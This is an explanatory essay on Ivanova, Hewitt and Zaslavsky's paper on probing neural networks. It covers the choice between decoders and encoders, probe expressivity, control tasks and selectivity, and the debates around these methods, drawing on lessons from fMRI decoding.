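# Anna Ivanova on probing artificial neural networks with lessons from neuroscience

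## What a probe is and what neuroscience had learned about it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many intermediate numbers, and nobody can tell what those numbers represent just by looking at them. A probe is a tool for finding out. A researcher records the numbers, picks a property of the input that they might encode, such as whether a given word is a verb, and trains a second model, usually a much smaller one, to relate the numbers to the property. If the second model does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the numbers carry information about the property. Neuroscientists had used much the same method on recordings of brain activity for more than a decade before machine learning researchers took it up, and had already run into many of its problems.

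Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) wrote *Probing artificial neural networks* to pass that experience on. Anna Ivanova and Noga Zaslavsky studied brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. John Hewitt was a computer scientist at Stanford who, with Percy Liang, had proposed control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe has merely memorised its answers. The three wrote the paper for *How Can Findings About The Brain Improve AI Systems?*, an online workshop at ICLR 2021, a large machine learning conference. The workshop limited contributions to four pages plus references. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so its advice depends on other people's evidence. They argue that a researcher's goal should determine the design of a probe, above all its direction (whether it predicts the property from the network's numbers or the numbers from the property) and its expressivity (the range of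 mappings it can learn).

The argument began among neuroscientists. Ivanova and Zaslavsky belonged to a group of six who were debating whether studies of brain activity should rely almost exclusively on linear models, which can only form weighted sums of their inputs. The group held a workshop in October 2020, and Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) presented the case to neuroscientists in *Beyond linear regression*. The 2021 paper acknowledges that collaboration and applies its reasoning to artificial networks. Ivanova later moved to Georgia Tech and returned to the theme as a senior author of He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*.

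### Activations, features and the mapping between them

Given the sentence "The guards watch the door," a language network first replaces each word with a list of numbers, then passes the lists up through a stack of layers. A layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, called an activation, from the numbers in the layer below. If every layer has 768 units, the word "watch" has 768 activations in each layer.

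A feature is something a person defines without looking at the network. Part of speech is a typical example. "Watch" can be a verb, but it is a noun in "The guard lost a watch", so the right label depends on the neighbouring words as well as the word itself.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky define a probe as a mapping F, learned from examples, between a network's activations X and features Y, with some constraints on the form F may take. To probe for part of speech, a researcher takes sentences in which a linguist has tagged every word, runs them through the network with its weights fixed, and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then fits F on most of the words and counts how often it tags the rest correctly. A probe that maps activations to features is a decoder, and one that maps features to activations is an encoder.

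Much of the later argument depends on the constraints. A linear decoder can only give each possible tag a score, which is a weighted sum of the 768 activations plus a constant, and pick the tag with the highest score. Without the restriction to weighted sums, F can be a neural network and do much of the computation itself. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, adds that a probe's performance depends on the probe and its training examples as well as on the original network and its training data. A figure such as 87.8% can't be interpreted without something to compare it with.

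### From brain decoding to network probes

Probing in neuroscience developed around functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers traditionally analyzed voxels one at a time. In *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, Cox and Savoy (2003) instead trained classifiers on the pattern across many voxels, and could tell which of ten kinds of object a person was looking at from 20 seconds of data. The classifiers worked equally well on scans taken more than a week later.

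Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, tried to decode a finer detail, the tilt of a set of stripes. Four people each looked at a ring-shaped patch of stripes while in a scanner. The stripes had one of eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, and flashed on and off for 16 seconds at a time. They shifted at random between flashes so that no point in the picture was reliably light or dark for a given tilt. Each person saw every orientation 20 to 24 times.

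In monkeys, neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns less than about half a millimetre wide. The voxels were 3 millimetres across, and de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, put the number of neurons in a voxel of that size at around 40,000, so the preferences within each voxel should cancel out. Kamitani and Tong guessed that each voxel would still have a slight bias towards one tilt, and that several hundred of these biases would add up to a usable signal. Their decoder had eight detectors, one per orientation. Each detector took a weighted sum of 400 voxels from V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, and the decoder chose the orientation whose detector had the highest output. They trained it on all but one of the scanning runs and tested it on the remaining one.

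The decoder's typical error (root mean square) was 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees for the four people, compared with about 53 degrees for guessing. In a second test, the same people looked at two overlapping sets of stripes, at 45 and 135 degrees, and paid attention to one of them. A decoder trained only on activity for single sets identified the attended set in nearly 80% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

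The experiment matters for probing because of a control that Kamitani and Tong ran on the pictures themselves. The linear decoder failed on the raw pixels because no weighted sum of pixels yields the tilt of stripes that keep shifting. The same decoder succeeded when they first passed the pixels through orientation filters with a nonlinear step, roughly as neurons in V1 do. They kept the decoder linear because a flexible nonlinear one could have built such filters itself. It could then have read orientation from the pixels, or from voxels with no orientation preference, and the researchers would have learned about their decoder, not the brain.

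Researchers also built encoders, which run the mapping the other way. In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008) described each of 60 nouns by 25 numbers, which recorded how often the noun appeared near verbs such as "eat" or "push" in a trillion-word collection of text. A linear model then predicted the activity of every voxel from those numbers. To test the model, they held back two nouns, say "celery" and "airplane", had it predict a scan for each, and checked whether the predictions matched the correct scans. Across nine participants, they did so 77% of the time, where chance is 50%.

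Network probes came later. Belinkov traces them to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that each represent a single word. In 2016 several groups began probing whole sentences and hidden layers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought the word "probe" to image networks and compared their probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure.

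Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a vector that stands for a whole sentence carries the sentence's length, its words and their order. To test for order, they gave a classifier the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and it had to decide which word came first. With vectors from a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, it was right up to 91% of the time. They also tried a much cruder sentence vector, a plain average of the word vectors. An average is the same whatever order the words come in, so it cannot hold word order, yet the classifier still reached 70%, against a baseline of 50%. Adi and colleagues suggested a likely reason, which is that some words tend to come before others in English, so the classifier could do fairly well from knowing which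 words were in the sentence. For example, "the" usually comes before "door".

### Decoding from the retina

Neuroscientists call the general version of this trap "decoding from the retina". Nearly everything a person sees arrives through the retina, so the pattern of light there must already contain the information needed to tell a face from a house. A powerful enough decoder could therefore sort faces from houses using recordings from the retina, but that wouldn't mean the retina recognises faces. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky use this example to warn people who probe artificial networks. The mathematics behind it is a short theorem called the data-processing inequality.

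The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(Y; X), which measures in bits how much a person who knows X thereby learns about Y. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a lion in a photograph (the example that Alain and Bengio use), it can never exceed one bit. Now let Y be the part of speech of "watch", S the sentence, and X₁, X₂ and so on the activations of the successive layers. The first layer is a calculation on S, and the second is a calculation on the first. No layer has any other access to Y. The quantities form a chain, Y → S → X₁ → X₂, and for any such chain

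I(Y; X₂) ≤ I(Y; X₁) ≤ I(Y; S).

Each step can lose information about Y or keep it. No step can add any.

The same conclusion follows without information theory. Suppose a decoder on layer 10 tags 97% of test words correctly. Layers 6 to 10 perform a fixed calculation on the output of layer 5, so a decoder on layer 5 could carry out that calculation and then apply the layer-10 decoder to the result. It would tag the same 97% of words correctly. A decoder on the network's input could do the same with layers 1 to 10. A probe with no limit on what it can learn could therefore decode from an earlier layer anything it can decode from a later one, so its best possible score never rises with depth.

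The inequality has two conditions. First, it compares complete layers. In most current language networks, the activations for one word draw on those of the other words in the layer below, so the 768 numbers for "watch" can pick up information about "guards" from one layer to the next. A researcher who probes one word at a time may therefore see a real gain, even though the total for the sentence cannot grow. Second, the chain has to run one way, and in the brain it does not. In Kamitani and Tong's attention test, the screen showed the same two overlapping sets of stripes whichever set the person attended to, yet V1 activity differed, which they attributed to signals coming back from higher areas.

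Real probes have limits, and their scores rise with depth. Alain and Bengio used linear probes to identify the object in each picture from the layers of ResNet-50, an image network. The error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, though no layer had added any information about the object. Part of that drop is an artefact of saving memory. They had reduced each layer to one number per channel, so the probe at the input had only three numbers to work with, while the probe at the end had 2,048. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks that had 1,024 channels each. Deeper layers make the classes easier to separate with a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between holding information and making it easy to use by comparing a raw dump of an image file with the picture of a lion that it encodes. The dump holds at least as much information,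 but a person can recognize the lion only in the picture.

Suppose a researcher finds that a powerful decoder can read part of speech from layer 10. The network may compute part of speech in layer 10, or it may compute it in layer 3 and pass the result through the later layers. It may also never compute it, in which case the decoder works it out from the identities of the words. The decoder's high score is equally consistent with all three explanations, so it can't show where the computation happens.

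Brain data show the same spread. Cox and Savoy decoded objects most accurately when they included lower visual areas, although higher areas are the ones that respond selectively to objects. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) repeats the stripes experiment with two macaques and just two orientations, and its decoder beat chance in nearly every area along the main pathway for object vision. In one animal it was right 66.1% of the time in V1 and 63.8% in an area near the far end of that pathway, so these accuracies alone cannot show where the brain processes orientation.

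A linear decoder narrows the possible explanations for successful decoding but doesn't settle which is right. Researchers have argued since 2005 over whether the decoder in the stripes experiment picked up traces of the orientation columns, as Kamitani and Tong supposed, or broader biases in how orientation preferences spread across V1. Ivanova and colleagues cite those biases as a case where the mapping relies on information that the neurons may not use. de-Wit and colleagues add that the decoder pooled voxels from all over V1, whereas a neuron in V2, the next area, receives input from only a small patch of it, so it is unclear what in V2 could do the same pooling. In their terms, the experimenter had received the information, but it was still unknown whether the rest of the cortex could.

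For some purposes, none of this matters. Kamitani Lab now translates brain activity into the internal features of a deep network, then uses a generative model to turn those features into images or sounds. A decoder that exploits some quirk of the blood vessels works as well as any other for this. But what a decoder exploits does matter to someone who wants to know where a network identifies "watch" as a verb. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky distinguish five research goals and ask how one should design a probe if decodability alone is such weak evidence.

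## Choosing the goal and the direction of the mapping

In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky recommend a direction for the mapping and a limit on its expressivity for each of their five goals. They call the goals representative and don't claim that the list is complete.

| Goal | Example | Direction | Limit on expressivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a feature is predictable | Can a decoder find out how large an object is from a network trained only on text? | Decoder | None |
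| Compare feature sets | Do phonetic or syntactic features better describe a layer? | Encoder | None in principle, with caveats |
| Guide a causal intervention | Which activations should a researcher change to test whether a network relies on part of speech? | Either | None in theory |
| Determine usability | Could the next layer easily extract part of speech? | Decoder | Should imitate how later layers read the activations |
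| Discover emergent structure | Do distances between words' activations mirror the syntax tree? | Either | The form of the mapping is the hypothesis |

A researcher who only wants to know whether object size is predictable should let the decoder learn any mapping it can, since restricting it could only lower its best possible score. This approach has the drawback illustrated by decoding from the retina. A researcher who wants to know whether later layers can use the feature should also choose a decoder, because a later layer would likewise have to extract the feature from the activations it receives. That decoder should be about as powerful as the later layer.

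Researchers looking for emergent structure in a network are studying the mapping itself. In 2019, for instance, Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for a linear transformation of a network's activations that would make the distance between two words match the number of steps between them in the syntax tree. An unrestricted probe could build the tree from the words, so its success would reveal little about how the network arranges them. Success with a linear transformation reveals more, and the finding is more interesting when the mapping is simpler.

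Comparing feature sets and guiding interventions take more argument, and later work bears on the advice for both.

### What decoders and encoders measure

A decoder's score measures how well the activations predict a feature, regardless of what else the activations encode. An encoder's score measures how much of the variation in the activations the feature accounts for. The two scores can therefore be very different for the same feature and activations.

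Suppose a layer has ten units, and two unrelated features, A and B, are each present in half of the inputs. Nine units output 1 when A is present and −1 when it is absent. The tenth does the same for B. A decoder can read A from any of the nine units and B from the tenth, so it decodes both with 100% accuracy. An encoder given only A predicts the nine units perfectly, but the best it can do for the tenth is predict the average, 0. Each unit has a variance of 1, so A explains 90% of the layer's variance and B explains 10%.

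The decoding scores don't show that nine times as many units follow A as follow B. This is why Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky prefer encoders for comparing feature sets. They argue that if phonetic features predict a layer's activations better than syntactic features do, the layer is closer to a phonetic processor than to a syntactic one.

The same layer also shows a weakness of encoders. If presence is coded as 1 and absence as −1, each input can be described by the sum A + B and the difference A − B. A linear encoder given both new features still predicts all ten units perfectly, because any weighted sum of A and B is also a weighted sum of A + B and A − B. But each new feature alone explains 50% of the variance, so the 90 to 10 split disappears. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn against what the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen named the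 "feature fallacy", the belief that a good fit confirms the particular features a researcher chose, when infinitely many other sets would fit equally well. They also regard the direction of the mapping as a technical matter if the aim is only to show that information is present, since either an encoder or a decoder can show that.

Direction matters more to a researcher who wants to change the activations, because the weights of the two kinds of probe mean different things. Suppose a network has two units. Unit 1 outputs A + D, where D is some unrelated property, and unit 2 outputs D alone. The best decoder for A subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, so it gives unit 2 a large weight even though A has no effect on that unit. An encoder's weights show that A affects unit 1 but not unit 2. A researcher who followed the decoder's weights and pushed unit 1 up and unit 2 down would also change D.

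Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out the general rules in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. When an experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, every brain signal that an encoder links to the stimulus is an effect of it. A decoder can rely on signals that the stimulus doesn't affect, like unit 2 above, and can ignore affected signals that only repeat information from other signals. The encoder rule requires the stimulus to be chosen at random, which most network probing doesn't do. For example, a researcher who takes sentences from a corpus doesn't assign parts of speech at random, and they correlate with word identity and position in the sentence.

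Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured the difference in image networks. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs and trained networks on the collection. They then found the true direction in which the timestamp moves the activations by comparing the same picture with and without it. They ran similar tests with brightened X-rays of hands and with artificial pictures of birds. An encoder came closer to the true direction than a decoder in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network. The decoder was better at identifying which pictures had the added feature.

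*Probing artificial neural networks* allows either direction of mapping for guiding interventions. It suggests an encoder for finding single units that respond strongly to a feature, and a decoder when the information is spread across a layer. Pahde and colleagues' results favour an encoder even when the information is spread out, at least if the researcher wants to add or shift a feature without changing anything else. An encoder for a yes-or-no feature is also very easy to fit, because its direction in activation space is the average activation with the feature minus the average without it.

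### An encoding probe for speech and text

Nearly all network probes were decoders when the 2021 paper appeared. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) cite the 2021 paper and build what they call an encoding probe. They apply it to BERT, a text network, and to wav2vec2, a speech network trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. wav2vec2 divides a recording into short frames, and each of its 12 layers has 768 activations per frame.

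For the speech experiments, they described each frame by the speaker's identity, acoustic measurements such as pitch, and the probability of each phone (an individual speech sound). They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the activations from all of these features together. Next they removed one feature set, refitted the regression and measured how much the unexplained share of the variance rose. A large rise means that the removed set contained predictive information that the others lacked.

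They also trained ordinary linear decoders. In the base version of wav2vec2, before any training for a specific task, decoders identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%, each at its best layer and averaged over classes so that common ones don't dominate. In the encoder, though, removing the phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker's identity did. This suggests that speech sounds shape the activations more than the speaker's identity does, even though they were decoded less accurately.

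The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ in their number of classes and their difficulty. Decoding and encoding can also disagree here because the speaker stays the same throughout a recording, so speaker identity alone can only account for differences between speakers' average activations. A small difference is enough for a decoder if it is consistent. Phones change many times a second, and activations that follow them vary a great deal from frame to frame.

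Shen and colleagues also trained a version of wav2vec2 further to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance in activity unexplained, while removing the phonetic features made almost no difference. A decoder could still identify phones from those layers with accuracy well above the baseline. The decoder's results alone would have shown that phonetic information survived the extra training, but not how little of the activity it accounted for.

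The same method addresses the worry that a decoder for part of speech may rely on word identity. Shen and colleagues compared a syntactic set of features, which included part of speech, depth in the syntax tree and position in the sentence, with a lexical set, a vector of 100 numbers for each word that stays the same in every sentence. In BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing the lexical set raised the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic set did. But removing the syntactic set still raised it, even with the word vectors in place. So word identity, as far as those vectors capture it, doesn't account for everything that the syntactic features explain.

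It is less clear how much of that remainder is grammar. The syntactic set includes a word's position and the length of its sentence, which the word vectors hardly predict. BERT receives each word's position as part of its input, so position alone could have produced some of the rise.

### When variance explained misleads

One feature set can predict a network's activations better than another because it is more detailed. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky give the extreme example of a set that lists every letter of every word in a sentence. This set would almost certainly predict activations better than syntactic labels, but a researcher would learn very little about the network from it.

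Shen and colleagues checked how much the level of detail in a feature set affected their results. When they compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the number of acoustic measurements, the vectors kept about 57% of their contribution in wav2vec2. With 10 numbers they kept about 29%. The longer vectors helped because they held more information about the words, not merely because they gave the regression more inputs, since shuffling a feature set among the frames had nearly the same effect as removing it. Shen and colleagues therefore put more trust in comparing one feature across networks than in ranking different features within a network. Their ranking of phones above speakers is safer than most because speaker identity needs more inputs, one for each of roughly 250 speakers, which is far more than the number of phones in English.

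Even when the level of detail matches, there is a harder problem: a network may depend heavily on a feature that explains little variance. If the next layer in the ten-unit example reads only the tenth unit, A explains 90% of the variance but has no influence on the output. The variance explained also depends on the scale of each unit's outputs. If the tenth unit's outputs were ten times larger, its variance would rise from 1 to 100, and B's share of the total would rise from 10% to 100/109, or 92%. But if the next layer also divided its weight on that unit by ten, the network would behave exactly as before.

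Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar mismatch in small networks they trained to report two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros, each through its own output. The easy feature was the value of a particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report in *Representation biases* (2025) that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard one only around 5%.

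That 5% affected the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse its answers about the hard feature, without changing those about the easy one, by shifting the activations along the direction that an encoder had found for the hard feature. The imbalance also depended on training. It shrank when the networks learned the hard feature first, and features rare in the training data explained less variance than equally difficult common ones.

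These experiments undermine the 2021 paper's inference from explained variance to function. An encoder can establish that phonetic features account for most of the variation in a layer, but this doesn't establish that the layer's function is to process phonetic information. The easy and hard features show that two equally necessary computations can differ tenfold in the variance they explain.

### How flexible a comparison should be

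When the goal is to compare feature sets, the encoder in the 2021 paper can learn any mapping unless the researcher has theoretical reasons to restrict it. In the companion paper for neuroscientists, Ivanova, Zaslavsky and colleagues instead recommend a limited mapping, often a linear one. Their example is a researcher who asks whether an early or a late layer of an image network better predicts activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. A powerful enough mapping could reproduce the computations of the layers in between, just as a powerful decoder can, and the early layer would then predict that activity at least as well as the late one.

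The argument has an exact form. Given unlimited expressivity and enough data, an encoder's best prediction for an input is the average activation over all inputs with the same feature values. Now suppose that feature set Z can be calculated from feature set Y. Inputs with the same Y then also have the same Z, so Y sorts the inputs at least as finely, and

variance explained by Z ≤ variance explained by Y.

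The more detailed feature set explains at least as much of the network's activations as the less detailed one, whatever the network does. At the extreme, the full text of a sentence explains 100% of a language network's activations, since the network normally computes them from that text alone.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky note that an unlimited probe provides no insight if one feature set determines the other, but they present this as a special case. It is common in language. A full syntax tree determines the depth of every word, and the words of a sentence usually determine their parts of speech. The companion paper therefore has the stronger argument. An unlimited encoder still makes sense when neither set determines the other, as with speakers and phones, though differences in detail can distort that comparison too.

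Even a linear mapping may be too flexible. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 image networks to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial judgments, and checked whether that network predicted them better than the other 19 did. With a full linear mapping for each network, the one that had generated the judgments predicted them best in fewer than 80% of simulations, even with 4.2 million judgments to learn from. With 100,000, it did so less than half the time. More flexible mappings predicted the human judgments better but made it harder to identify which network had generated the artificial ones. These percentages are for choices between pictures and don't carry over to recordings of neural activity, but the companion paper describes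 the same conflict between fitting well and telling candidates apart.

A very strict mapping can fail too. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, trained copies of an image network from different random starting points. They wanted a mapping that would match each layer to the same layer in another copy and keep different layers apart. Pairing individual units did badly because it often missed the similarity between matching layers. A seven-layer MLP captured that similarity but also made different layers look more alike. Overall, it did slightly better than linear regression. The best mapping reversed the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its output, fitted a linear mapping, and applied the nonlinear step again.

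Thobani and colleagues could choose that restriction because they knew how the network worked. When researchers don't know this, Ivanova and colleagues propose judging each feature set by the complexity of its mapping as well as its accuracy. If two sets predict the activations equally well, the one that needs the simpler mapping may be the better description.

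## Choosing how expressive the probe may be, and checking it with control tasks

The complexity of the mapping also matters for decoders, since a decoder that can learn enough may tag words correctly just by recognising each word and remembering its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same decoder on another task that it can solve only by memorising words.

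### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language network with two recurrent layers on top of a fixed vector for each word. Their data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. To build the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, making common tags more likely so that the overall mix of tags stayed about the same. If they drew "adverb" for "watch", the correct answer for every "watch" in the collection became "adverb".

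A word's meaning, ending and neighbours don't help predict a randomly assigned tag. ELMo can't have learned the tags, because they were assigned after it was trained. The decoder has to see "watch" in its own training sentences, memorise the tag, and recognise the word again from ELMo's activations. It can only guess the tags of words that weren't in its training sentences. If 95% of the test words had occurred in training, the highest possible score would be 95% plus whatever the decoder got right by guessing on the rest.

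Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Decoder | ELMo layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On ELMo's first layer, the large MLP beat the linear decoder by 0.1 points on real tags, but it also learned arbitrary tags for more than 90% of words, so the gain is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task but lowered it by 12 points on the control task, so part-of-speech tagging hardly needed the other 990 units. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe,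 didn't help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the large MLP's selectivity was 4.1.

The linear decoder also memorised a good deal, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right. The most selective decoder isn't always the best choice. When the task was to find each word's parent in the syntax tree, an MLP was right 92.3% of the time, though its selectivity was −0.7. A bilinear decoder, the nearest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, was right 89.0% of the time. Hewitt and Liang thought a bilinear decoder might be unable to extract some information about syntax, and suggested using an MLP for this task but constraining it until its selectivity improved.

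Their result for ELMo's second layer complicates the ranking of layers. Earlier studies had found that decoders tag words a little more accurately from the first layer, which suggested that it represents part of speech better. The linear decoder was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer but 5.4 points more selective. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a decoder may recognise individual words more easily there and use them to guess the tag. In that case the first layer's lead would come from word identity. But the accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, says that the result "merely reopens the question". Selectivity measures how much a decoder can memorise, and a decoder that could have memorised the tags may still have read part of speech directly.

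### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a feature Y and the activations X:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about a word's tag, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(Y | X) directly, because that would take the true probability p of each tag given the activations. A probe supplies estimated probabilities q instead, and its average loss on new words (the cross-entropy) is

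H_q(Y | X) = H(Y | X) + KL(p‖q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is never smaller than the true uncertainty, and

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | X).

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Restricting the probe can only loosen it. Under this definition, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode part of speech or the probe has learned the task, because learning the task means approximating the relation between activations and tags.

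Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. "Watch" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with a guess for unfamiliar words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's examples. The MLP often mistook singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe itself was combining two separate cues. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the linear decoder made more mistakes overall, so it is more likely to mislead.

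They do think that probes need a baseline, but they change the input where Hewitt and Liang change the labels. Their control function c replaces a word's activations with a vector that depends only on the word, and what they measure is the gain:

gain = I(Y; X) − I(Y; c(X)).

Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information context adds in a multilingual version of BERT. They covered eleven languages, training 50 MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best. The control used fastText, a set of ready-made word vectors. BERT's activations gave more information about part of speech than the fastText vectors in only five of the eleven languages. In English, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 and the fastText vectors to 0.39, so context added 0.16 bits of information. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its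 parent, BERT gave more information in every language, but never by more than about 12% of the initial uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor test of how much a network encodes about syntax, because the word alone nearly determines it.

In Turkish the gain was −0.13 bits. The true information gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations identify the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Even the best of 50 MLPs failed to exploit this. A further control shows the same problem. It gave each word an arbitrary starting vector, which identifies the word as surely as fastText does, yet it left 0.64 bits of uncertainty in English. The difference between 0.64 and 0.39 reflects how easily a probe learns the tags from about 200,000 training words, not information about which word it is.

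So the estimates depend on what is easy to learn, which the definition was meant to exclude. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". They also concede that, by the data-processing inequality, a perfect probe would reveal something about language and nothing about BERT, because BERT's activations for a whole sentence hold exactly as much information as the sentence. This makes their advice much weaker for anyone who wants to understand a network, since a better probe gets closer to a number that doesn't depend on the network.

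### Disputes over the baseline

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's question by rearranging the same equation:

H_q(Y | X) = H(Y) − I(Y; X) + KL(p‖q).

If the probe has a lower loss on one network than on another, that network's activations may hold more information about the feature, or the probe may have fitted them better. The loss alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

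Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent apart from irrelevant terms. This argument is less convincing because their derivation treats the control labels as independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, and the activations identify the word. Otherwise no decoder could have scored 92.8%. When Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion were about as weakly correlated, at 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations that low mean that the two criteria would often pick different probes.

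Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where selectivity seemed to be a misleading measure of a probe. They trained 200 artificial input tokens to place before each sentence, kept the weights of the language network GPT-2 fixed, and had GPT-2 produce the tag as its next word, without a separate classifier. This method tagged 94.3% of words correctly, compared with 94.0% for an MLP and 89.6% for a linear decoder. On a GPT-2 with random weights, its accuracy was 13.1%, barely better than always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.9%. Prompting appeared to learn the least on its own while extracting the most from the trained network.

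Yet it had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear decoder, because it got 74.5% of the random tags right. With random weights in GPT-2, that control score fell to 7.7%, and the MLP's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. A control score therefore depends on how easily the probe can recognise words from the network's representations, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

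The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other probes, since prompting works through GPT-2's own layers and random weights may handicap it more than they handicap a classifier outside the network. Li and colleagues couldn't say why prompting did so badly there. Still, the fall in control scores undermines the simple view that selectivity is a property of the probe.

### What the research goal settles

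The list of goals in *Probing artificial neural networks*, which Hewitt co-wrote, implies that the two sides were asking different questions, and the paper doesn't choose between them. Pimentel and colleagues wanted to know whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, and the 2021 paper places no limit on the decoder for that goal. On the separate question of usability, it cites Hewitt and Liang's memorising probes as evidence that a decoder's success doesn't guarantee that the network can use the feature.

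This explains how both sides could look at the same 97.3% and disagree about how much it showed. It also gives a researcher a reason to choose between them before seeing any results. But selectivity doesn't measure usability. If the goal is usability, the decoder should be about as powerful as the later layers, which may be able to recognise individual words. A decoder that memorises words could then be imitating those layers faithfully, in which case penalising it would be a mistake. Selectivity is better understood as a check on one rival explanation, that the decoder relied on word identity, and that explanation can be a problem whatever the goal.

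The goals also don't determine how far to restrict a decoder. Many neuroscientists think it should be linear, because a neuron in the next area roughly takes a weighted sum of its inputs. A feature that a linear decoder can read would then need little further computation before the rest of the brain could use it. Kamitani and Tong restricted their decoder partly for this reason. The argument carries over easily to artificial networks, where a unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the layer below.

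Ivanova and colleagues doubt that linear decoders closely match how later brain areas or network layers use information. Some studies decode from electrical or magnetic recordings of the whole brain, but no brain area receives input from everywhere, so only the experimenter uses the information in that form. Where a brain area could plausibly use the recorded activity, it probably draws on few of the available neurons and combines their signals nonlinearly. In artificial language networks, nearly all the steps from one layer to the next are also nonlinear, so a linear decoder can miss features that the next layer could easily extract.

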